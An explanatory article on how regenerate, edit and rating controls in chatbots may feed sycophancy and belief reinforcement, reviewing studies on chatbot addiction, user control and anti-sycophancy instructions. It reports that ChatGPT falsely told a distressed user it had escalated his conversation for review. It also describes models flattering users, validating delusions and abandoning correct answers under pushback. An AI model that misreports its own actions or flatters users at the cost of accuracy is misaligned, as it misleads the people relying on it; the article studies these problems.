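# Regenerating, editing and rejecting chatbot answers: effects on sycophancy and belief reinforcement

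## What the controls do, and what sycophancy and echo chambers are

Output controls let a chatbot's user regenerate, edit, reject or rate its answers. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT have them, and so do companion apps, where a user may talk with the same invented character for months. Their most obvious use is to replace or fix a bad answer. A language model, the program behind a chatbot, can answer one message in many different ways, and the first answer is often not a good one. The dispute about these controls concerns personal conversations. Some people think they let users correct a machine and control how they use it. Others fear that users will keep whichever answer flatters them, and that in an emotional conversation this strengthens their existing beliefs.

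Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she shouted at her sister over the bill for their mother's birthday dinner and walked out, and asks whether she was wrong to leave. The chatbot suggests that she owes her sister an apology. She dislikes the reply and presses regenerate. This time the chatbot calls her anger understandable and her leaving a healthy boundary, and she continues the conversation from there. Neither the model nor the information she gave it changed between the two replies.

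### How each control works

A chat model produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Before each token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the context: the text the model reads before it answers, including earlier turns and any stored memory. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. If x is the context and the answer y consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole answer is

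P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

In the simplest case, regenerating draws a new y from the same P(y | x). Suppose that after the words "You were" the model assigns 0.6 to "right", 0.3 to "hurt" and 0.1 to "unfair". About one draw in ten will continue with "unfair", and because each later token depends on the earlier ones, the rest of that answer will probably be consistent with that word. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. At a low temperature, the software picks the most likely token nearly every time, so retries come out almost the same. In SillyTavern, an interface for chatting with language models, a user can click a word in a reply to see the alternatives at that position and their probabilities. If the user picks another word, the message regenerates from that point.

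Both answers are drawn from the same distribution, so the second doesn't correct the first or show that the chatbot has reconsidered. Ars Technica's *ChatGPT's new branching feature is a good reminder* (2025) makes a similar point using a related feature, saying that chatbots "aren't people with fixed viewpoints".

What a product does with the rejected answer matters as much as the new answer. Cloudscape's *Response regeneration* (2025), part of Amazon Web Services' guidelines for software designers, describes a pattern in which the new reply replaces the old one and the earlier conversation stays in the context. If the user regenerates a reply further back, the system also removes every message that followed it. Other products keep all the versions and let the user switch between them. Scholarly's *Retrying with a Different Model* describes a research tool in which the model uses the displayed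 version as context for the next message. Under either design, when the woman writes again, the model's context includes her account of the dinner and the reply she preferred, but not the advice to apologise.

Some retries, though, draw from a different distribution. Dartmouth's *How do I regenerate responses to my prompts?* describes a menu with "Try Again", "Add Details" and "More Concise", and the last two pass an instruction to the model along with the request. Scholarly's retry button lets the user send the message to a different model. A retry in an old chat may also go to a different model if the company has replaced the original. A user can also type "regenerate" as a new message, as one member of OpenAI's forum advised ZhurinovBeket in *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, because ChatGPT's own button overwrote the earlier answer. Unlike the retry button, this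 leaves the unwanted reply in the context, followed by a request for another, and the model may well treat that request as a sign of displeasure.

Editing one's own message changes x. If the woman goes back and adds that her sister had insulted her first, the model computes its probabilities from a different story, and the conversation continues on a new branch from the edited message. The software handles the edit the same way whether she is adding a fact she forgot to mention, which makes the new answer better informed, or slanting her account because she disliked the first answer.

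Some companion and role-play apps also let the user rewrite the chatbot's reply. Before each answer, the software sends the model the whole conversation as one text, with markers showing whose turn is whose. The user's edits to a reply appear under the chatbot's marker, and the model normally has no separate record of its original reply, so it continues from the altered text as if it had written it. Someone who deletes the advice to apologise and types in "Your sister has always been jealous of you" will probably get later answers that fit that sentence. ChatGPT has a narrower version of this feature. OpenAI's *Working with writing blocks and code blocks in ChatGPT* describes drafts inside a reply, such as an email, that the user can edit directly. ChatGPT can then use the latest version of the draft when the user asks a follow-up question. The user could edit a letter to the sister this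 way, but not the advice around it.

A thumbs-down does not necessarily change the current chat, but it can make that chat available for training. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a user who has opted out of training rates an answer, the entire conversation may still be used for training. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user rates a Claude answer up or down, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years, separates it from the user's identity before use, and may train models on it. Neither page states how many rated conversations are actually used for training. Developers can also make ratings take effect much sooner. In the chatbot described in GDP Labs' *Message Interaction*, a memory system uses thumbs ratings to adjust the tone, length, clarity and language of later replies to the user.

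### Which products offer them

The table gives the controls in four widely used products as of 2026.

| Product | Regenerate a reply | Edit one's own message | Edit the chatbot's reply | Rate a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Any reply | Any message | Drafts and code blocks only | Thumbs up or down |
| Claude | Unconfirmed | Yes, by one press report | Unconfirmed | Thumbs up or down |
| Gemini | Latest reply only | Yes, by one press report | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
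| Character.AI | Yes ("swipe"), with a daily cap | Unconfirmed | Probably | Unconfirmed |

"Unconfirmed" marks a control that may well exist but for which no reliable source was found. Replika, a companion app, has no row because all of its controls are unconfirmed.

The ChatGPT entries come mostly from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, which says users can edit any of their messages, retry any response, or branch into a new chat from an earlier point. OpenAI's newer help page, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, has no section on editing or retrying, so these entries may already be a little out of date. Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps* says users can regenerate only the most recent response and can move between versions with arrows. The claim that Claude and Gemini let users edit earlier prompts comes from AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, which is weaker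 evidence than a company's own page.

Character.AI, where users talk with invented characters, calls regenerating a "swipe". According to RoboRhythms' blog post *Character AI Added a Daily Swipe Limit. Here Is What to Do*, an account-wide daily cap on swipes began on March 18, 2026, and users who reach it must pay in the app's currency, subscribe, or wait. The "probably" in the table is based on TechIssuesToday's *Why Character AI's edit button goes missing sometimes*, a troubleshooting article about restoring the edit button on a bot's message.

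These features change over time, so a study of "the regenerate button" covers one company's version of it in one period. In spring 2026, AI Productivity reported that OpenAI had restricted ChatGPT users to editing their latest message and retrying the latest reply, and had announced the change only on a help page. Users complained of the same restriction in the forum thread *Cannot Edit Old Messages Or Reroll Responses*. According to the GPT-5.5 page, users can again edit earlier messages and retry earlier replies. In August, some users found that after an edit they could no longer reach the earlier branch.

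### Sycophancy, validation and control

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answer to what the user believes or wants to hear, in ways that make the answer less accurate or the advice worse. In a simple factual case, a user claims that Nice is the capital of France and the chatbot agrees. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, take that example from older research and argue that it misses a more consequential kind, social sycophancy, which is excessive affirmation of a person's actions, perspective or self-image, even where no factual claim is at stake. A chatbot can be sycophantic in this sense while disagreeing with the user. If a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong and the chatbot assures her that she did what was right for her, it contradicts her stated belief but tells her what she hoped to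 hear.

The first definition depends heavily on the phrase "at the cost of accuracy". If the sister really did promise to split the bill and then refused to pay, a chatbot that agrees she broke her word is being accurate, even if that is what the user wants to hear. Agreement becomes sycophancy when it depends on who is speaking instead of on the facts. One way to test for this is to have the sister present the same facts about the dinner and ask the same question. If the chatbot tells each woman that she was wholly in the right, it is agreeing with whoever asks.

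Sycophancy is hard to judge from a single reply because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, personal questions have no agreed correct answer. They therefore compare models with people. Among other material, they used posts from a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They selected posts where the community had voted that the writer was in the wrong, then counted how often a model affirmed the writer anyway. The researchers acknowledge that the human replies probably reflect American norms and that the main measure counts only explicit approval. A chatbot that skips the question of fault and goes straight to practical suggestions may also be accepting the user's version of events.

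Validation is the experience of having one's feelings, actions or views affirmed. It is something the user experiences, whereas sycophancy is a behaviour of the model, and it may or may not be warranted. The chatbot might tell the woman that it is painful to be left with a bill on an evening meant for her mother. That comforts her without endorsing anything she did, and the chatbot can still advise her to ring her sister. This comfort may even make the advice easier to take. The risk is that "your anger makes sense" turns into "you were right to walk out", which is a different claim even though both feel like support. Even endorsing an action may be harmless if the action was reasonable, as Cheng and colleagues say about the general advice questions in their study.

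A sense of control is a user's feeling that they determine what the chatbot says, which can differ from the control they have. A user who swipes through four replies and keeps the fourth may feel that she directed the result, but she could choose only from what the model produced and could not have predicted the fourth reply. Users can also have more control than they feel they have. In the forum thread *Please restore the previous chat-branch and prompt-navigation behaviour* (2026), a user named Andy writes that he copied part of a message into an Outlook draft before editing it because he no longer trusted ChatGPT to keep the original. Another user replied that a data export should still contain every branch. Steering is deliberate action to change or correct how a chatbot behaves. Someone can feel in control while steering very little, and successful steering doesn't always bring that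 feeling.

An echo chamber is a setting in which a person mostly meets their own views repeated back. The term usually describes a group, such as an online community whose members all agree, but here it may consist of one person and one chatbot. If the woman returns to the same chat every evening for a month, each answer draws on her account of her sister, her later additions to it and the replies she chose to keep, with nothing from the sister herself. A long private chat is not necessarily an echo chamber, though, because the chatbot could still raise a doubt or ask how the sister saw the dinner.

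### The causal chain

The worry about output controls depends on several steps happening in order. A company offers a control, and people use it in emotional conversations and to remove unwelcome advice as well as clumsy prose or broken code. They then get different answers from those they would otherwise have had, and these answers change what they believe about themselves or the person they are discussing. Finally, the company may train a later model on their ratings or conversations, and that model then gives more agreeable first answers to everybody, including people who never use the control.

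Each step can fail even if the others hold. Users might regenerate mostly because a reply was too long. They might regenerate an unwelcome answer and get the same advice in other words, because the model gives that advice nearly every time. They might keep the flattering version and enjoy it, but not follow its advice. The company might discard the ratings or weigh them against other evidence of quality.

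When choosing among answers does alter which ones people keep, this is a selection effect, and the model itself doesn't change. The effect can then build within a chat without retraining, because the kept reply enters the context and shapes the next one. Choices can also affect answers through training, which is slower but reaches other users. Cheng and colleagues suggest that positive feedback can amplify sycophancy this way.

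Most research tests only one step of the process. Cheng and colleagues, for example, assigned participants to a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot to measure how agreeable answers affect people's views of a conflict. Their experiments therefore provide evidence about how answers affect beliefs, but not about whether people with a regenerate button would have ended up with the sycophantic answers. That depends on why people press the button and how much the model's answers vary.

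## The case that output controls encourage people to seek validation

People who worry about output controls think that being able to get endless new answers teaches users to treat criticism as a faulty result and to keep trying until the chatbot approves. A friend who thinks you owe your sister an apology will probably still think so if you ask again, and may get tired of the question, but a chatbot will produce another answer as often as you like. These critics expect the habit to form most easily in people who are lonely or upset, because an approving reply brings them relief.

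Much of the argument comes from research on compulsive chatbot use. In *The Dark Addiction Patterns of Current AI Chatbot Interfaces* (2025), M. Karen Shen and Dongwook Yoon looked for features that might make chatbots addictive. A dark pattern is a design that manipulates people into serving someone else's interests, often at their own expense. According to Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction*, Shen and Yoon combined earlier research on addiction with an inspection of eight chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Character.AI and Replika. They identified four features: answers that vary unpredictably, the way answers appear on the screen, notifications, and empathetic or agreeable replies. They did not study users, so their analysis gives reasons to expect an effect but doesn't measure one.

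### The slot-machine argument

A vending machine gives a drink for every coin, so if a coin produces nothing, most people stop after one more try. A slot machine pays out after an unpredictable number of plays, which psychologists call a variable-ratio schedule. A gambler learns very little from a losing play, since the next one could still win. In laboratory experiments, animals that receive food on such a schedule press a lever rapidly and continue for a long time after the food stops.

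The woman who walked out of the birthday dinner could learn to use the regenerate button in the same way. She presses it and the chatbot again suggests an apology. The software draws each answer at random, so the next one could still be different. She presses again, and this time the chatbot takes her side. The relief she feels rewards her for pressing. The next time she gets unwelcome advice, she presses the button sooner, and she keeps going after one or two bad answers because last time a good one followed a bad one.

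Addiction researchers distinguish positive reinforcement, in which an action brings something pleasant, from negative reinforcement, in which it removes something unpleasant. Regenerating a critical answer can do both, by bringing approval and, in some products, taking the criticism off the screen.

Shen and Yoon compare unpredictable chatbot answers to a slot machine, because uncertainty about a reward tends to increase the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in seeking rewards. Five of the eight chatbots show an answer word by word and two make it fade in, which Shen and Yoon regard as a cue that a reward may be coming, like the graphics on a slot machine. In Iyer's account, the uncertainty applies to every answer, including the first. The regenerate button adds the chance to repeat the gamble at once, without writing anything new. Character.AI's daily cap on swipes strengthens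 the comparison, because users who run out can pay for more.

In 404 Media's *Inside ‘AI Addiction’ Support Groups*, David, a 40-year-old web developer from Michigan, compares the rush he gets from chatbots to pulling the lever of a slot machine. If he dislikes an answer, he can ask for another until he hits what the article calls "the jackpot". He describes the attraction as "what am I gonna get?" and says he sometimes spent eight hours of a working day this way. His account shows that a person can experience regenerating as gambling, but he is only one user, and the article doesn't say that his jackpot was agreement. He used chatbots for coding and erotic stories as well as therapy sessions, so the jackpot might have been a good scene in a story.

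Only parts of this argument rest on direct evidence. Answers to the same message vary, and users prefer some to others. The finding that unpredictable rewards keep people and animals repeating an action comes from gambling research and laboratory work unrelated to chatbots, so applying it to chatbot users is an analogy. Shen and Yoon did not test whether people retry more often when the answers vary, or measure dopamine as they did so. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a review of 48 articles, describes the reinforcement of a "dopamine loop" as hypothesised and calls for studies of the brain and cognition.

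*Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* cites a related study of young adults in Bogotá who, under certain conditions, found using generative AI more reinforcing than money. This suggests the tools are rewarding, but it doesn't support the point about unpredictability, because a reliable tool can be rewarding too.

However, a randomised trial provides evidence against the idea that most people who try companion chatbots become hooked on them. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants either talked with a companion chatbot or played word games each day for three weeks. Four weeks later, 14 of the 65 people in the chatbot group who answered a follow-up survey said they had continued after the study ended, compared with 40 of 65 in the word-game group. Word games may be a demanding comparison, since many people find them hard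 to put down. The trial also doesn't settle what happens to a lonely minority, and the researchers did not compare chatbots with and without a regenerate button.

### A conflict between uncertainty and agreement

Vasiliu contrasts chatbots, which always reply immediately, with social media, where people who post cannot know whether anyone will respond. This difference weakens the slot-machine comparison but doesn't refute it. A slot machine also responds to every pull, but the gambler doesn't know whether she will win, and a chatbot user may be just as unsure whether she will like the reply.

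A more serious difficulty is that two of Shen and Yoon's features, agreeableness and uncertainty, work against each other. Suppose each answer has a probability p of pleasing the user, and count a pleasing answer as 1 and any other as 0. The variance, a standard measure of uncertainty, is then p(1 − p). It is highest, at 0.25, when half the answers please the user, and falls to about 0.05 when 95 in 100 do. A chatbot that nearly always approves is therefore more like the vending machine, and its user has little reason to press regenerate. The slot-machine effect should be strongest with a chatbot that is agreeable some of the time and frank the rest.

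Some users say constant approval drew them in and don't mention a gamble. Michigan Public (2026) reported on a support group whose members had spent hours talking with chatbots that continually affirmed them. One member, James, called this addictive. If he is right about his own case, the agreeable first answers were addictive enough by themselves, and output controls may have made little difference.

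### The "AI Genie"

Shen and Yoon returned to the subject with three colleagues in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), this time using accounts from users. They searched Reddit for posts and comments about addictive chatbot use, from ChatGPT's release to the end of April 2025. They collected 794 entries from 14 forums and judged 334 relevant. Three coders sorted what the writers said about symptoms, design features, personal circumstances and attempts to stop.

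The researchers checked whether the coders interpreted the entries alike using Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the coders agreed no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agreed. Kappa was .69 on an early sample of 85 entries. Many disagreements concerned people who discussed chatbot addiction without saying they had it, so the team limited the analysis to people describing their own problem. Kappa then rose to .78 on a new sample of 78 entries. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, that corresponds to agreement on 89% of judgements. This is good evidence that the coders applied the categories consistently, but kappa doesn't measure whether the writers were right about themselves.

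The coders identified three types of reported addiction. In escapist roleplay, the largest (125 entries), people became absorbed in invented worlds and characters. In pseudosocial companionship (86), they became attached to a chatbot as a friend or partner. In the epistemic rabbit hole (13), they could not stop asking questions. The remaining 110 entries had no clear type. Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 109 described constant thoughts about the chatbot, 63 conflict with work, study or other parts of life, and 45 failed attempts to cut down.

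The researchers attribute these accounts to what they call the "AI Genie", users' ability to get exactly anything they want with minimal effort. It combines an almost limitless supply of topics, characters and chats with a high degree of customisation, all available by typing a prompt. One writer described making a perfect fantasy world where "everything was under my control and no problems existed." (The researchers paraphrased all quoted entries to protect the writers' privacy.) For this person, control was a large part of the appeal. The argument against output controls is that this appeal is dangerous, because a sense of control feels good whether or not it leads to better decisions, and a chatbot that the user can always correct never requires her to deal with another person's view.

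Regenerating an answer could resemble both a genie, which grants the wish, and a slot machine, which usually doesn't. Each try is uncertain, but someone who keeps trying is increasingly likely to get the answer she wants at least once. She could then feel both the excitement of a gamble and the confidence that she will eventually get it. This is perhaps the most persuasive version of the worry, but it combines two of the researchers' ideas, and neither of their studies tested the combination.

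Their counts give it limited support. In the roleplay type, 22 of the 125 entries (about 18%) mentioned customisation as part of the attraction. In the companion type, 13 of the 86 (about 15%) mentioned agreeableness. These are probably underestimates, because nobody asked people about particular features. More importantly, customisation stands out among people making stories and agreeableness among people seeking company. The worry about output controls concerns people who shape the chatbot's answers to get approval, and the researchers do not report how many did. Customisation as they describe it covers scenarios, tone and topics, so it includes requests that have nothing to do with seeking praise, such as asking for a gloomier villain.

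The accounts of agreeableness are more relevant. One writer who struggled with self-esteem described getting hooked on a "false sense of validation and love" and endless compliments. Shen and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's "predictable" positivity sustains this kind of intimacy, and that each validating reply encourages the next message. Predictable positivity is more like a vending machine than a slot machine. When they compare their results with the 2025 analysis, they find support for two of its features, agreeable replies and immediate display, but do not claim support for unpredictable answers. The closest evidence of unpredictability they quote is a remark by one of the compulsive question-askers about the unmatched "variety of new responses".

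The researchers searched for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession", then kept only entries from people who described themselves as having the problem. That is a reasonable way to learn what a rare problem feels like, but it leaves out everyone who uses the same features without trouble. People who regenerate answers and stop when they have a decent one have no reason to post about it in a recovery forum. The entries therefore can't show how common the problem is, or whether people who customise their chatbots are more likely to develop it.

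The study also cannot establish cause. Loneliness came up in 23 entries of the companion type, and a lonely person might use a chatbot heavily, enjoy its compliments and neglect her friends without the compliments causing the neglect. Shen and colleagues used correspondence analysis, which maps which categories tend to appear together, and they present the links they found as associations. They did not isolate the regenerate button, and it isn't among the design features they connect with the three types. The study bears on why some people keep returning to chatbots in emotional conversations, but it did not test whether they use output controls to get rid of unwelcome answers.

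### The dispute over "addiction"

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) object to the word "addiction" in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*. They argue that new technologies often provoke moral panics and that researchers have a record of treating everyday habits as illnesses. At least four questionnaires for "ChatGPT addiction", they point out, borrow their criteria from substance use disorders. Before calling a behaviour addictive, they want convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment (being unable to manage work, study or relationships). They found no such evidence for chatbots, and warn that the label could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation.

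Shen and colleagues present their study partly as a reply to critics. In UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, Yoon complains that "some researchers deny it's even a real issue" and blames deliberate design decisions by some companies. The entries do report what the critics ask for, including neglected schoolwork and people deleting an app and then downloading it again. They make it hard to deny that some people are suffering, but they are weaker evidence of a distinct disorder, because no clinician assessed the writers and some described problems that may have come first, such as daydreaming that had long interfered with their lives.

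Reviews of the wider research are closer to the critics' view of the label, though both take possible harm seriously. Vasiliu notes that neither of the two main diagnostic manuals recognises a chatbot disorder, and suggests a spectrum from healthy heavy use to problematic use. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies and found that researchers used "addiction", "dependence" and "overreliance" inconsistently, sometimes as synonyms. Almost all the studies were surveys, mostly taken at a single point in time, and more than half drew on college or university students. The reviewers call for more experiments and for studies that follow people over time.

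The worry about validation doesn't depend on how this dispute ends. The woman might press regenerate twice on a single evening, keep the reply that takes her side and never call her sister. No one would say she was addicted, but she would have used the button to avoid advice she needed. Someone else might lose whole days to a fantasy story, rewriting the chatbot's lines without ever seeking its approval.

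## The case that control over answers serves the user

People who defend output controls point out that chatbots make mistakes in personal conversations, as they do elsewhere. The chatbot might confuse the woman's sister with her mother, or assume that she agreed to pay for the whole dinner. If she can't correct the error, later answers build on it. The chatbot might also turn flirtatious, or lecture her about alcohol because she mentioned wine. She has no duty to put up with that, and rejecting such answers has nothing to do with wanting flattery.

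Defenders also argue that the first answer isn't necessarily honest, since a model that tends to flatter will often do so on its first try. Controls let the woman ask for bluntness, or rewrite her message so that it no longer gives away the answer she hopes for, instead of being stuck with the first result. If four in five answers flatter her, one try gives her a 20% chance of a frank answer, and three tries give her about a 49% chance of at least one. Retrying also helps someone who is looking for flattery, so the benefit depends on what the user wants.

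### Why people want some control

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2018) asked people to predict students' scores on a standardised test and paid them for accuracy. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model they knew was imperfect. They chose the model considerably more often if they could adjust its forecasts, and did better as a result. People who could move a forecast by only two percentile points were about as willing to use the model as people who could move it by ten.

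For chatbots, this suggests that people who can fix small errors will keep using a tool that is mostly helpful. But the forecasting model was better than the participants at forecasting, so they were right to use it. People might also accept a sycophantic chatbot more readily if they can adjust its answers, and then the extra trust would be a mistake. The experiment also limited how far participants could change the forecasts, which kept them from spoiling good ones, while most regenerate buttons have no comparable limit.

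Feeling in control is also poor evidence of being in control. In one experiment in Ellen Langer's *The Illusion of Control* (1975), office workers bought $1 lottery tickets. Some chose their ticket and others received one at random. When a researcher later asked how much they would sell their ticket for, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

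Regenerating an answer differs from picking a lottery ticket because the user reads each reply before deciding whether to keep it. Her choice affects which answer she ends up with. She would be under an illusion if she thought the fourth reply was sounder than the first because she selected it.

A chatbot can also offer control that doesn't exist. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes what happened when Allan Brooks realised that ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions for nearly a month. Brooks wrote that someone needed to report this to OpenAI. ChatGPT said it would escalate the conversation for internal review, and when he doubted this, it claimed that his expressions of distress had automatically triggered a flag. Adler calls these false promises. Brooks was trying to correct the product for other users, and for a while his only evidence that he had succeeded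 was what ChatGPT told him.

### What studies of chatbots found

Chien, McKee and colleagues (2024), in *Recourse for Reclamation*, let chatbot users overrule a filter that blocks possibly offensive replies, and asked them how they felt about the new control. These filters often wrongly flag words that marginalised groups use about themselves, so a person who asks about queer theory may get a refusal.

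The filter scored each reply from 0 to 1 by estimating the probability that it was offensive. The ordinary version blocked every reply that scored 0.35 or more. The adjustable version blocked only those that scored 0.7 or more. For scores from 0.35 up to 0.7, it warned the user about the phrases involved and asked whether she wanted to see the reply. If she did, it asked whether to filter similar replies in future. Thirty volunteers from Google DeepMind talked about identity with Chinchilla, an early language model, for up to ten minutes under each version. The researchers analysed data from the 27 who passed an attention check.

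Participants chose to see a blocked reply every time they had the option. They gave the adjustable version an average usability score of 66.8 out of 100, compared with 58.9 for the ordinary one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 2.6 to 13.8 points. However, they agreed less that the chatbot let them modify its responses, by 0.81 points on a five-point scale.

Chien and colleagues had expected the opposite, and they suggest that the new option led people to expect broader control than they got. This is plausible because participants could unblock a reply but not change what it said, and in two conversations the chatbot kept writing in Chinese despite requests for English. The pilot was small and its volunteers came from groups interested in responsible AI, so the estimates are rough. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that adding a control automatically gives people a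 sense of control.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) had a more encouraging result with a different kind of control in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. Chatbots adapt their answers to clues about who is asking. The researchers built a display that shows the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, as inferred from the model's internal activity, and lets the user change those inferences.

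While LLaMa2Chat-13B, the model they used, processes a conversation, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to estimate each trait from one of these lists. If x is the list and θ is the set of weights the probe has learned, the estimated probability that the user has the trait is

p = σ(x · θ)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. To make the model answer as if the user had a different trait, the software moves x in a direction v associated with that trait:

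x′ = x + Nv

Here N sets the strength of the change. The team tested this on 30 questions for each trait, generating answers for contrasting users. GPT-4 matched the answers to the intended users in 93% to 100% of cases. In one of the surprising effects, the chatbot had offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but claimed there were no direct flights after the researchers changed the setting to low socioeconomic status.

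Nineteen people then used the chatbot to plan a party outfit, a trip and an exercise programme. They did one task in an ordinary chat window, one with the display added, and one where they could also correct the display and have the chatbot regenerate its answer. On average, they rated their wish to use the controls at 6 out of 7, and the researchers report that they felt more in control. Nearly half found biased answers by switching traits and comparing the results. One woman got better answers after setting her gender to male, which made her trust the chatbot less.

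This is some of the defenders' best evidence, because people learned something about the answers by using the control. On the dashboard, a user could change one assumption and see what depended on it, whereas an ordinary retry produces another answer without showing why it differs. But the researchers did not test whether their dashboard reduced sycophancy, and no participant used it to discuss an emotional problem. Sixteen of the participants were students or researchers, and the displayed traits were correct only 78% of the time after six turns of conversation.

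*Customizing Emotional Support* (Zheng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) studied people closer to those in the dispute. The researchers invited 22 people with moderate to high social loneliness to build their own support chatbots on a website called ChatLab and use them for seven to ten days, then interviewed them. Participants could describe themselves and the character they wanted, edit the resulting instructions, and choose an avatar and one of 70 voices.

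Some of the lonely people in the study built a chatbot for emotional support, while others wanted one for confronting sources of stress, discussing ideas or getting to know themselves better. Participants also shaped their chatbots to encourage open and honest conversation. This suggests that lonely people who can make almost any companion they like don't all choose one that flatters them. The study wasn't designed to measure whether these choices did them good. The researchers also encouraged participants to customise their chatbots, so people may do less of it at home.

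The timing of a choice also matters. Someone who is calm when she sets up a chatbot may sincerely ask it to challenge her. The regenerate button gives her another choice after the challenge has arrived, when she is hurt and can get a different answer with one click. Her first choice may be a poor predictor of her second.

In the largest of these studies, *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 354 US adults who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least monthly. From an audit of 87 chatbot apps, they listed nine security and privacy controls, including deleting a conversation, turning off memory and opting out of model training. Each participant imagined four chatbots, each with a different control, and rated how that control would affect their willingness to confide, their feeling of protection and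 the chatbot's usefulness for support.

Deletion had the largest positive effect, although many participants doubted it would erase everything. Multifactor authentication, such as a code sent by text message, made people feel protected but less willing to use the chatbot, because the extra step gets in the way when they are upset. The results were similar whether people had anxiety, low mood or a relationship problem in mind.

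None of the nine controls changes an answer, so the study shows only that people expect some controls to make them more willing to open up. Greater openness could help or harm them. Kwesi and colleagues cite earlier research on a "control paradox", in which people who have more control over their data disclose more and face greater risk. Control over answers might have a similar effect if users who know they can correct the chatbot become less cautious about what it tells them, but the survey did not examine this.

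### Using controls against sycophancy

Some users try to steer a chatbot away from agreement, though critics mostly imagine them steering it towards agreement. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. They searched for 73 terms related to sycophancy, because many people who complain about flattery don't know the technical word, and sorted the relevant discussions into themes.

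Some users recognised flattery from stock phrases of praise. Others put the same question to another chatbot, checked a book, or noticed that ChatGPT reversed its answer when they changed the wording. One person building a start-up deliberately proposed bad business ideas and found that ChatGPT supported them all. To get franker replies, users assigned the chatbot a role or rephrased their requests, for example as firm commands.

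The posts are good evidence that some people want less agreement from chatbots and work to get it. They don't show how many people do, because the search terms favoured those who had already noticed the problem. They also don't show how well these people's methods worked, which would require controlled tests.

One method users reported was to pose as someone else. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a closely related idea on 60 disputes, such as whether roommates should wash their dishes straight after dinner or leave them to soak. The researchers presented the same position once as "my" opinion and once as "their" opinion. They measured the model's support for it as a difference in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. With two possible answers, this equals

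support = ln(P(position) / P(opposing position))

Suppose a model gives washing the dishes straight away a probability of 0.8 when the user holds that view. Its support is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If the probability drops to 0.5 when the roommate holds the view, support falls to 0. The argument about dishes hasn't changed, so the difference comes from whose side the user is on. The paper's remedy is to let the model consult a copy of itself that doesn't have the biasing information. A user can get part of the same effect by describing the quarrel as one between two strangers, although a slanted description will still favour one of them.

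Many chatbots also let users save a standing instruction that applies to every conversation. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) includes two examples. In the milder one, the user asks the model to consider whether a claim is correct before agreeing and to point out problems gently. The firmer one includes the line "Treat the user's claims as hypotheses to evaluate, not as instructions to agree."

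Tests of such instructions have had mixed results. *The Silicon Mirror* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, on 437 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Telling the model to be truthful reduced its sycophantic answers from about 42 (9.6%) to about 9 (2.1%). A much more elaborate system reduced them to 6. For this model and these questions, a sentence that any user could write achieved most of the improvement that the elaborate system did.

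*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found smaller gains. The researchers included a user's false belief in each question and then added an instruction against sycophancy. The instruction reduced shifts from a correct answer to the user's mistaken one by at most 6.5 percentage points. It also made some models more hesitant, so a user who asked for candour could get a vague answer instead. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, DeepSeek and Doubao moved from a correct answer to an uncertain one at rates of 21.8% and 20.9%.

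Both tests used factual questions whose answers the researchers could check. There is no answer key for whether the woman was wrong to walk out, and a model might follow the instruction by criticising her whatever she had done. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) raises the related problem that a model which resists its user may also resist good evidence. If the woman remembers that her sister had promised in writing to split the bill, the model should change its advice.

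A test on emotional conversations would be more relevant to the dispute, but its results could also be misread. Suppose researchers simulated users with delusions and found that one instruction cut the chatbot's validation of those delusions by three quarters. Readers would still need to know the starting rate. A fall from 40% of replies to 10% is a three-quarters cut, and so is a fall from 4% to 1%, but in the first case the chatbot would still validate delusions often. A test with simulated users also couldn't show whether a real person with delusions would write the instruction or leave it switched on.

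Rejecting an answer is a riskier way to correct a chatbot. United Nations University, discussing a study of how models respond to challenges, describes "regressive sycophancy", in which a user's objection pushes the model from a right answer to a wrong one. Objections that cited a source were particularly likely to cause this. A user who writes "that's wrong, research shows the opposite" may take the chatbot's agreement as confirmation that she corrected it, when it has only given in.

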